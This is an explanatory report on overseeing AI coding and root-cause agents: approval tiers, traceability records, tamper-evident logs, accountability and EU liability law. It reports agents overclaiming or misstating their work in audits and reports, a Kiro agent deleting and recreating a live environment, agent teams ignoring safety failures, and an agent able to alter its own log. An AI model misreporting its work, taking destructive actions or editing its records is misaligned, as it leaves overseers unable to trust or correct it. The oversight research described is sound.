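The agent that wrote the change shouldn't choose the tier. GitHub's limits by file path are crude, but ordinary software can apply them, and an agent can't bypass them by describing its change confidently. Cursor's approval agent relies more on judgement. It can score each pull request for risk, and it won't approve any that score above the company's limit. It waits up to about eight minutes for other AI reviewers and withholds approval if one hasn't finished. But if a reviewer skipped the change or never started, the agent decides without it. On Cursor's Team plans, any member can edit the automation, so a company that relies on these tiers has to watch who changes the settings as well as who changes the code.

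A company can also move changes into a lower tier by limiting the damage they can do. Suppose each fix goes to 1% of visitors first, and ordinary software restores the old version if errors rise. If that caps the loss at $1,000, a $150 review prevents only $40 of damage on average, and merging without human review is reasonable. But the cap holds only for faults that raise errors. If a fix silently drops addresses, the software would release it to everyone.

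Few companies know their own error and catch rates, but they can measure both. The "shadow mode" in cubic lets a team test automatic approval before the product submits any real approvals. The team can compare the changes cubic would have approved with those that people rejected or later had to undo. To measure the human catch rate, a company can put a few deliberately wrong fixes into the review queue and block them from going live. These should include tidy fixes for the wrong cause, because a test with only obvious bugs would overstate the reviewers' catch rate.

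## Traceability: the record behind a diagnosis and a change

*Traceability* is the ability to reconstruct from records what the agent read, concluded and did, and under whose permission. If a company discovers in January that a fix it approved in November was wrong, it needs to find out which logs the agent read, what other causes the agent ruled out and what the reviewer saw.

An agent's explanation of its own work is easier to read than a record, but the model generates it like the rest of its text, so the explanation can leave out or misstate what led to the conclusion. The software around the model creates the record by storing each tool call as it happens. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, point out that a coding agent writes its own plan and final report but not the log.

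### How well agents' accounts match their actions

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each report with the log. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file, although all the files fitted into the model's input and even one line from a file counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and their successors may do better. Still, a root-cause agent that reports "no errors in the other services" may never have queried some of them.

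Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that contradicted the log or went beyond it. They also sorted 339 claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them, and 25 of these presented an unproven cause as established. In one case, a program played no sound, and an assessment during the work suggested that an audio component might not be receiving any. The final report stated as fact that the component carried no audio.

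Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that an agent's report mentions only about one action in eleven. Most of that is unavoidable, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Their more important result for diagnosis is that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. An agent that planned to check recent releases but skipped the check might therefore give the impression that it had done it. Both studies used SWE-chat, a collection of sessions from public repositories, so they don't independently confirm each other, and agents inside companies may behave differently.

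Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a *chain of thought*, which may not be a reliable record of the decision. Researchers test this by adding a misleading hint to an exam question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers in which 12 open models had followed a hint, and found that the reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of them. The rate ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% between models, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another.

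Syzbot, Google's automatic bug-finder for the Linux kernel, publishes records of its agents' runs, and one of them shows how a stated reason can differ from the logged actions. In syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026), an agent had to decide whether a patch was worth testing. Its instructions were to examine the source code with its tools. The log shows only one tool call, which submitted the answer, while the "Thoughts" field cites the model's "understanding of the codebase". The answer was right, because the patch changed only documentation and the prompt contained all of it. The log also records 60 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, but the displayed thoughts run to more than 100 words, so they are probably a summary that software wrote afterwards.

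A better way to find out what influenced a model's answer is to change its input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked why Gemma, a Google model, misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. This applies the counterfactual test for root causes to the model's own decision. If a company suspects that a planted log line influenced a diagnosis, it could remove the line, rerun the investigation many times and see whether the diagnosis changes, provided it has kept everything the model read.

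### What the record should hold

The following record is for the web form that loses addresses containing "ł". The details are invented.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Alarm for label-printer crashes, November 3, 09:12; no person involved | Why did the agent run, and did anyone ask for it? |
| Identity | Investigator agent, session 4471 | Which actions were the agent's and which were an engineer's? |
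| Authority | Its own read-only role; restricted view of order records for one hour, approved by A. Ruiz at 09:21 | Who let it see customer data? |
| Versions | Model release of October 14; instructions, revision 31; crash playbook, revision 8 | Which other runs used the same faulty instructions? |
| Data read | Printer logs for 24 hours; code of three services; 3,112 order records without addresses or names | What could it have leaked, and could an outsider have written any of it? |
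| Queries | Q1 to Q7, each with its time range, permissions, status and stored result | Does the evidence support the claim? |
| Rejected hypothesis | The order service loses addresses. Phone orders use the same service and kept theirs (Q4) | Did the agent consider this, and was it right to drop it? |
| Conclusion | The form's new rule deletes "ł". Losses began with the October 27 release (Q5), and an invented address disappears in a test (Q6) | What did the agent claim, and how sure could it be? |
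| Not checked | Older browsers | Where should the next investigator look? |
| Change | Pull request 812: one line of the rule and one test | What should an engineer undo? |
| Approval | B. Okafor, 11:40, after opening Q5 and Q6 | Who permitted it, and on what evidence? |
| Result | No further losses in two weeks | Did the repair work? |

The version field should identify every model used in a run and the revisions of its instructions and reference documents. Kiro's team can change the model from run to run and uses cheaper models for sub-tasks, so one investigation can involve several models. Instructions and reference documents also change. If a team records which revisions each run used, it can search once to find every run that used a faulty one, such as the outdated document at Kiro.

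Rejected hypotheses are the easiest part of the record to leave out, because nobody needs them while the diagnosis looks right. If the diagnosis later proves wrong, the team can use them to tell whether the agent never considered the true cause or dismissed it on bad evidence. The playbook probably needs another step if the agent never considered the cause, while a mistaken dismissal means the team should examine the query that returned the evidence.

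### From a claim to its query

Kiro's agent links each claim it posts to the query that produced it, and Somarouthu says software automatically checks the agent's arithmetic. The agent used to post all its work in threads that customers could see, which annoyed people even when the work was accurate. It now posts one short message there and puts the details in a work log.

A link to a query is useful only while the query returns the same result. Logs expire, some entries arrive late, and "the last 24 hours" covers a different period tomorrow. The record should hold fixed start and end times and a copy of the result. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) describes a stricter link made of a quotation, its position in the source and a *hash* of the source. A hash is a short string computed from data. In practice it changes whenever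 the data does, so a reader can use it to check whether the source has changed since the agent read it. A matching hash shows that the quotation is genuine, but a person still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

*LEDGER* (2026) turns a session into a graph that lets a reviewer trace a claim to the actions and files behind it. Software can track file reads and test runs reliably, but some of the links between those events and the claims depend on interpretation and can be wrong, so it helps to record where each link came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) separates citations the agent gave from those someone else inferred later. Without that distinction, an engineer who finds good evidence in January for a diagnosis made in November could make it look as if the agent had relied on that evidence at the time.

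Some of the checking can be automated. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found only 60%. But in a sample of claims from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, an automatic judge accepted 67% while a human coder accepted only 36%. A company should test an automatic checker against human judgements before relying on it.

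### Conventions for recording agent activity

Companies that use several agents need the records in one format. OpenTelemetry, an open telemetry standard that many monitoring products support, is developing one. It already describes a trace as a set of *spans*, each a single timed operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends this to agents. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, lists the operation names: "invoke_agent" for a call to an agent, "chat" for a call to a model, "execute_tool" for a tool and "retrieval" for a document search. Engineers can then examine a root-cause agent's work in the same monitoring software that the agent uses to investigate failures.

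The format is still changing, and in May the agent conventions had only "Development" status. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for telemetry, reports that version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider and version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol. A search that uses only the new field name will miss older runs, so each record should include the version of the format. Honeycomb's list of operations doesn't include approvals or rejected hypotheses, so a company has to add those itself.

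*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) uses PROV, a general standard for recording where things came from, to track approvals. It links each claim to its evidence, the model version that drafted the claim and the person who approved it.

### Who wrote the change

The repository's history should also show that an agent was involved, because an engineer who finds a suspicious line usually looks there first. Three ways of marking an agent's involvement are in use.

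| Mark | What a reader learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | An agent submitted the change | It may not show who started the agent |
| A co-author line in the description | A person and an agent both contributed | Anyone can add or delete it, and it doesn't show who did what |
| The Linux kernel's tags | A model helped, and a named person takes responsibility | It depends on that person's honesty |

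The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. A person must review the code, sign it and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line discloses the use of AI. The rule dates from Linux 7.0, released in April 2026. It followed a 2025 meeting where, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), maintainers insisted on human accountability for every patch.

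That line originally named the tool and the model version. In July, Brauner (2026), a kernel maintainer, proposed in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* to replace both with "LLM", for large language model, arguing that the names were free advertising for software companies and gave readers little information. Corbet (2026), reposting the patch under the same title, noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags. The documentation now uses the shorter form. In the discussion, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding what the model did, as in "LLM [triage, tests]". This would help reviewers of a root-cause fix, because what they need to check depends on whether the model found the cause or only wrote a test.

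Disclosure also fails when people forget it. In a mailing-list reply about three patches for a USB driver, Kroah-Hartman (2026) answered a contributor who had left out the disclosure tag, although a model had found the bugs and written the patches. The code would not necessarily have revealed this. Giving an agent its own user account is more reliable in this respect, because the platform adds the agent's name.

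Syzbot's patches combine a person's name with a link to the agent's work. When a reviewer approves a patch, the system adds that person's "Signed-off-by" line and forwards the patch to the public lists (Nogikh, 2026, *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes*). By early August, maintainers had merged nine of these patches. Kaniewski submitted a patch for a fault in which two parts of a file system take the same two locks in opposite orders, so each can wait for the other forever. The patch description includes this diagnosis, the names of two Gemini models, the change that introduced the fault, the exact version of the code, and links to the bug report and the agent's run. Because the run record includes the model's name, dropping that name from the tag loses little information when the patch has such a link, but without the link it becomes much harder to find every change that a faulty model version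 produced.

### Runs that nobody can repeat

An engineer can replay a record by going through the stored queries and results again, but rerunning the agent may give a different diagnosis. Models choose words partly at random, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that a model's output can vary even at the setting meant to prevent this. By the time of a rerun, the provider may also have withdrawn the model, and the failing system has usually changed. Yang and colleagues couldn't restore the original environments from their transcripts, and they had to leave 56 disputed claims unresolved because they couldn't settle them from the records.

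A replay can show what input the agent received, while repeated runs can only estimate how often a similar agent would reach the same conclusion. One correct rerun doesn't show that the first run's wrong answer was a fluke.

A small test that reproduces the failure lasts longer than either. In the web-form case, running the test on the old code will still make the invented address disappear, whatever has happened to the model. The kernel's procedure calls for AI assistants to note the exact version of the code before they start, to try to write such a test for any bug that isn't trivial, and to state plainly what they couldn't build or test.

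### Records the agent could alter

An agent that can edit its own log can delete the record of a mistake, perhaps only while tidying up files. The software that runs the agent should send each entry to a store where the agent's identity has no permission to write, change or delete entries. The systems that the agent queries keep their own access logs, which provide a second check. If each session has its own credential, as in Kiro, those logs can show which session made a request.

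Administrators can still alter the store. A *hash chain* makes this detectable by computing a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where eᵢ is entry number i and H is the hash function. Changing entry 5 changes h₅ and every later hash. Somebody who controls the whole store could recompute them all, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that other people run. The chain protects only what the software recorded. If a tool call bypassed the recording software, the chain will be intact and the call will be missing.

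### Secrets and retention

A complete record contains everything the agent read, including any login tokens in the logs. SWE-chat used one program to remove credentials and another to remove personal details, and a company can do the same before it stores a record. But the stored text then differs from what the model read, so an investigator can't test whether the missing part influenced the diagnosis. Removing secrets before the model reads the logs is better because the record then matches what the model read. Hashing a secret is a poor substitute for removing it if the secret is easy to guess, because anyone can hash a list of likely values, such as email addresses, and look for a match.

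How long to keep the record is harder to decide. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false police tip, so a company that deleted its records after 30 days would have had none left to examine. Keeping everything for years preserves the evidence, but it also exposes years of customer data to theft and conflicts with the duty to limit how long personal data is stored. Some companies are also legally required to keep logs for a minimum period.

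A company can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of the record for different periods. The identities, versions, query texts, hypotheses and approvals take up little space, and the company can keep them for as long as the change remains in the code if it checks them for copied personal details. It can delete the raw results sooner. It should then store those results separately and include only their hashes in the hash chain, so that deleting a customer's data doesn't break the chain. If the data is easy to guess, each hash should include a random value that the company deletes along with the data.

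Before deleting the results, ordinary software can save the figures that the diagnosis depends on. For the web form, these are the daily counts of orders without an address, which identify no one but still show that the losses began on October 27. This works less well when the evidence is a single customer's request. The company then has to choose between keeping personal data and losing the ability to check the diagnosis, and it should choose before the deletion date.

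## Accountability: who answers for the agent's conclusions and actions

A record can show that an agent deleted a database under a role that one engineer configured and another used, but not which of them, if either, should answer for the loss. *Accountability* is the duty of an identified person or organisation to explain an outcome, correct it and bear its consequences. In everyday speech the word also covers several related ideas, which are distinct even in a simple case, such as when an agent's repair to a shop's payment page makes the page charge some customers twice.

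| Notion | The question it answers | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | What made the difference? | The agent's change, and also the lack of a test that would have stopped it |
| Responsibility for a task | Whose job was it? | An engineer had the job of reviewing changes to the payment page |
| Accountability | Who must explain the outcome, correct it and bear its consequences? | The head of payments inside the company, and the company towards its customers |
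| Blame | Who do people think did wrong? | Perhaps the reviewer, whose name is on the approval |
| Legal liability | Whom can a court order to pay? | The company, which owes the customers their money |

The reviewer may have done the job well and still missed the fault. The head of payments may have to explain the double charges to the board despite having done nothing wrong. The agent caused the harm but appears in only one row of the table.

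### Why an agent can't be accountable

An agent can do some of what accountability requires. It can write an explanation, although agents' accounts of their own work often differ from the log, and it can write the code that corrects the fault. But it can't bear the consequences. Trent (2026) writes in *Don't Blame the Bot* that an agent can't be fired, explain itself to a regulator or absorb the cost of a mistake.

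A company can switch off an agent or replace its model, which may well prevent the next mistake. But this does not compensate the customers who paid twice, and the company pays for the replacement.

Companies can be accountable as well as humans, because a company has money that a court can take and officers who have to appear when a regulator calls them. A legislature could in principle require an insurance fund for every agent, from which injured people could claim. But a person or company would still have to pay into the fund and decide what to change after a failure, and so would remain accountable.

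### The candidates

Seven parties might have to answer when a root-cause agent does harm. Each controls something different.

| Candidate | What they control | Why they may be the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who started the agent | The task and the moment | An alarm may have started it |
| The approver | Whether this change goes live | They may have lacked the time or the evidence to judge it |
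| The team that owns the service | Tests, releases and rollbacks | Another team may have let the agent in |
| Whoever set the permissions | What the agent could damage | They may have followed a company template |
| The employer | Staffing, deadlines and the decision to use agents | "The company" can mean that no individual acts |
| The tool vendor | Default settings, warnings and the software around the model | The customer may have switched the safeguards off |
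| The model developer | How the model tends to behave | It knows nothing about the customer's systems |

More than one party can be accountable for the same failure, to different people. The service team answers to the company's management, and the company answers to its customers. Arguments about agents often go wrong because each side names a true cause and treats it as if it settled who is accountable. One example is a dispute between Amazon and the Financial Times.

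### Thirteen hours at AWS

On February 20, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI tools had contributed to at least two AWS outages, which a senior AWS employee called "small but entirely foreseeable". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which cited four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, an AWS AI coding tool, make changes to a customer-facing system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

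Amazon published a rebuttal the same day. It attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted AWS about it. AWS told CRN that the region was in mainland China and that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless a user configures it otherwise (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

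The newspaper's sources linked the second outage to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding assistants. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* reports that a spokesperson then told GeekWire the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The two sides therefore agree that an incident took place but disagree about which part of the company it affected.

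Kiro's choice of repair and the breadth of its role could both have caused the December interruption. In its rebuttal, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose to delete the environment. If it did, a more modest repair would have prevented the interruption, and so would a narrower role, because the system would have refused the deletion. Amazon is right that the role was dangerous whoever used it, but that doesn't show that an engineer with the same role would have deleted a working environment to fix a small problem.

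Neither claim settles who should answer for the deletion. "User error" suggests that the engineer using Kiro was at fault, but that engineer may not have known that their permissions were broader than expected, and somebody else may have configured the role. If Kiro asked before acting, the engineer approved the deletion and could have stopped it. If somebody had turned off the approval request, whoever allowed that on a live system has more to answer for. Amazon didn't say in its statements which of these happened.

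Blaming "AI error" would mean blaming the people who build Kiro, who also work for Amazon. AWS therefore had to answer to its customers whichever explanation was right. The dispute mattered mainly for Kiro's reputation, because Amazon both uses these tools and sells them to AWS customers, as GeekWire notes.

After the interruption, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder comments that this doesn't fit well with the claim of simple user error. A company can improve its safeguards without having been at fault, so the new rule isn't an admission of fault. But it does show that AWS could have prevented the interruption by changing a rule, which an individual engineer couldn't do.

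### What Amazon changed after the retail outages

A similar dispute followed in March over Amazon's shopping site. The Financial Times obtained an email and a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported, based on the newspaper's story, that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the sign-off as one of the measures that Treadwell wanted to introduce at a weekly meeting, and reports that Amazon denies engineers need it. Amazon then published a second correction, which called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. The company may have planned the sign-off rule and then dropped or never finished it, so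 the evidence does not support citing it as established practice.

There is better evidence for a broader rule. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in an internal approval tool and pass automatic reliability checks. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives the same outline and also reports Amazon's denial of the sign-off rule. The reset and the denial are consistent if the reset applied to every change in those systems, whether or not an AI had helped to write it. Another advantage of such a rule is that nobody has to prove who wrote a change.

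The outages had different causes. One on March 2 produced wrong delivery times, about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and NDTV reports that Amazon's AI tool Q partly caused it. Amazon acknowledges a role for AI in only one incident, presumably this one, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Another outage, on March 5, resulted in 6.3 million lost orders after somebody released a change without the formal documentation and approval process.

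Amazon says that the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems allowed a "user error" to have a broader impact than it should have. The first claim is hard to accept, since the engineer would presumably not have made the mistake without the tool's advice. The second is more useful, because Amazon admits that its systems turned one person's mistake into a large outage. But calling the mistake a "user error" overlooks whoever left the wiki out of date and whoever let the tool draw on it.

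### The approver as a crumple zone

The simplest rule would be that whoever approves an agent's change answers for it. The platform has recorded the approver's name, so nobody needs to investigate seven candidates for responsibility. The approver also had the last chance to stop the change, and a person who expects to answer for a change has a reason to read it.

Many open-source projects have adopted something close to this. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. Some projects make the human contributor responsible for understanding, checking and maintaining whatever the AI wrote. But a company's reviewer usually doesn't choose the agent or the deadline, unlike an open-source contributor, who chose to use the agent and can take a month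 over the patch.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term for situations in which a person is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the human operator's expense, according to EPIC's summary of Elish's work.

*Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column about the idea, lists the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber test car. The Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators also found that Uber had switched off the car's own emergency braking while the computer was driving and had supervised its drivers poorly, but prosecutors did not criminally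 charge the company. The case shows that a person can deserve some blame and still take far more of it than their control over the outcome justifies.

An approver can end up in the same position. If a company sends a reviewer 30 of an agent's changes a day and each needs 20 minutes, the reviews would take ten hours a day. If the reviewer also can't open the customer logs behind the diagnosis, the approval mainly serves to record who will be blamed if something goes wrong.

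One reply to the objection is that people should be accountable for what they control. The reviewer answers for what a careful person could have noticed with the time and evidence available. The manager who set the number of reviews answers for the shortage of time, and whoever designed the access rules answers for the logs the reviewer couldn't see. This is fairer than blaming the last person to approve the change, and it gives responsibility for each problem to someone who can fix it.

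Many people share control over an agent. If each answers only for their own part, a customer who was charged twice may hear from each of them that the rest of the problem belongs to somebody else. A company can avoid this by naming one owner for each service, who answers for the whole outcome and to whom the others answer for their parts. The owner needs at least the power to switch the agent off, refuse a release and demand more reviewers. An owner without those powers takes the blame for failures they could do little to prevent, and the duty belongs to whoever withheld the powers.

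### Learning without punishment

Many software companies investigate failures in *blameless reviews*, where everyone involved describes what they did and what they knew, and the company promises not to punish honest mistakes. The promise matters because the people who know most about a failure often have the most to lose by describing it. An engineer who approved an agent's fix without reading it will say so only if it is safe to, and the company needs to know because other engineers may be doing the same.

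A review can be blameless and still provide accountability, though critics suspect that "blameless" means nobody answers for anything. Accountability has three parts: explaining the failure, correcting it and bearing the consequences. A good review produces the explanation and the corrections, with a named person and a date for each correction. The company can still bear the consequences by compensating its customers. A separate process with different people can deal with anyone who concealed a failure or knowingly bypassed a control. The separation is never perfect, because a manager who hears an admission in a review will remember it when deciding promotions.

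Amazon has such a practice, a review process called Correction of Error, which it says examines incidents whatever their effect on customers. But reviews can produce documents that embarrass a company. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays the Financial Times's finding that a document for the March meeting at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon may have removed it because it was wrong, as its later statements imply. If it was right, the engineers at the meeting lost a clue to the cause. Keeping the earlier version, with a note on why the text changed, would have let them judge whether the reference was correct.

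Roytburg also reports that Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January. That doesn't show that the cuts caused the outages, but a review that must leave out staffing levels couldn't determine whether they were a cause.

### When every agent leaves it to another

People tend to act less when others could act instead, a pattern psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents show the same pattern and whether naming one agent as responsible changes it.

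In the main experiment, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide which one to miss. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27, which would cost at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

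In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. The researchers tried five Claude models and ran most combinations about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was about 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. How a model performs alone is therefore weak evidence of how a team of its copies will behave.

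Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Each coder was following instructions by staying within its own part of the program, which is usually what an engineer wants.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't reliably help either. Making one coder the *safety lead*, with the job of checking the whole system and permission to change any file in it, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager.

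The researchers also estimated how much of each remedy's benefit came from an agent testing the whole program, finding the harm and trying to fix it. Across the five models, a team with a safety lead scored 0.264 higher on the 0-to-1 safety scale than an ordinary team. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the advantage to 0.064, so they explain about 76% of the gain. They explain only 6% of the gain from the written specification, which seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious.

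This is good evidence that a named lead changed how the agents behaved, but weaker evidence about the mechanism. Another model, Sonnet 4.6, classified the behaviours from the transcripts. Its input included each run's final score, which may have biased the labels even though each one had to be supported with a quotation. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, and the combined remedy still left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short. All the models were Anthropic's, and none of the teams was investigating a failure.

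The safety lead was responsible for a task but not accountable, because nothing would have happened to it if patients had died. Naming a safety lead still helped, which suggests that part of the benefit of clear ownership comes from knowing that a problem is yours and being allowed to fix it, without any threat of punishment. Blameless reviews are based on the same assumption.

Root-cause agents often work in chains that resemble these teams. One agent diagnoses the label printer's crash, a second checks the plan, and a third adds the null check, but none is responsible for checking whether the parcels arrive. A company could give that responsibility to a fourth agent, the lead. But letting the lead change any file would conflict with least privilege, so it may be better to let it only stop the chain and call a person. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test this weaker authority, and the lead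 may achieve less with it.

### Product liability in the European Union

The law determines who must compensate an injured outsider, and in the EU that law is about to change. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. Software developers, including providers of AI systems, are manufacturers according to the Directive's introductory text, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.

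The manufacturer's liability doesn't depend on fault. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. That defence fails if the defect came from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update that safety required. The manufacturer can therefore be liable if an agent's fix is wrong or if a necessary fix is never released.

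Several other provisions bear on root-cause agents.

- Only natural persons can suffer the damage that the Directive covers: death, injury, and harm to property or data, except property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used professionally. A shop that loses orders has to rely on other law.
- An outsider's part in the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. If an attacker planted the log line that misled the agent, the manufacturer still owes the injured person the full amount.
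- No contract can limit or exclude liability towards the injured person.
- A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The disclosure rule creates a problem for blameless reviews, because a judge may read a frank account of a failure. A cautious lawyer might advise engineers to write less, but a company with no account of what its agent did will struggle to rebut a presumption against it. Claims are possible for ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 for injuries that take long to appear, which is also a reason to keep some agents' records much longer than a typical log.

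It is less clear whether an injured person could claim from the company that made the agent. The Directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, and defines a component as something integrated into the product or connected with it. The agent's patch fits that definition, but the agent itself usually doesn't, because it stays with the product's manufacturer like any other engineering tool. Courts have not yet ruled on this.

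A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing theirs, and that twelve more countries had drafts. An injured person generally can't sue a private company under a directive that their country hasn't yet adopted. The drafts also differ. Under the directive, courts may presume a defect when a claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving one, but the Finnish and Swedish proposals drop the word "excessive", which could help people whose case depends on how an AI system works internally.

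### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, and an agent that repairs an online shop is not normally one of them. An agent could be high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the electricity supply. An agent intended for evaluating employees could also be high-risk, which matters for companies that want to use root-cause reports to decide whose code breaks most often.

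Those duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the listed high-risk uses. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the date is August 2, 2028. Once the duties apply, a company that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This legal requirement comes close to answering Elish's objection, because a company would break the rules if it named an overseer without giving them the means to oversee.

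The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as routers and most software sold in the EU. According to Springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application*, most of the act applies from December 11, 2027, but the duty to report has applied since September 11, 2026. Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that this duty covers products already on the market, even unsupported ones, and depends on what the manufacturer knows.

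A root-cause agent's finding may count as the manufacturer's knowledge before anyone reads it. For example, an agent might find at 2 a.m. on Saturday that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and post this to a ticket that nobody opens until Monday. The authorities would decide whether the company "knew" on Saturday, and it would be unwise to assume they would say no. The company should name someone to receive such findings at any hour.

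### Financial controls and vendors' contracts

American law has no general rule on who may approve an agent's code, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies to code that affects a listed company's accounts. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify the company's financial reports and its internal controls. Management must assess those controls every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must assess them too. Auditors commonly test who can change financial software and who approves each change.

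If an agent changes how a billing system counts revenue, the company must be able to show that its controls covered the change, even though the Act doesn't mention AI agents or require two approvals for a pull request. If the controls didn't cover it, and a serious error in the accounts could have gone undetected, management must disclose a "material weakness". The law makes the two officers responsible for the system of controls, which they can influence, although neither will ever see the pull request. It leaves responsibility for individual lines of code to others.

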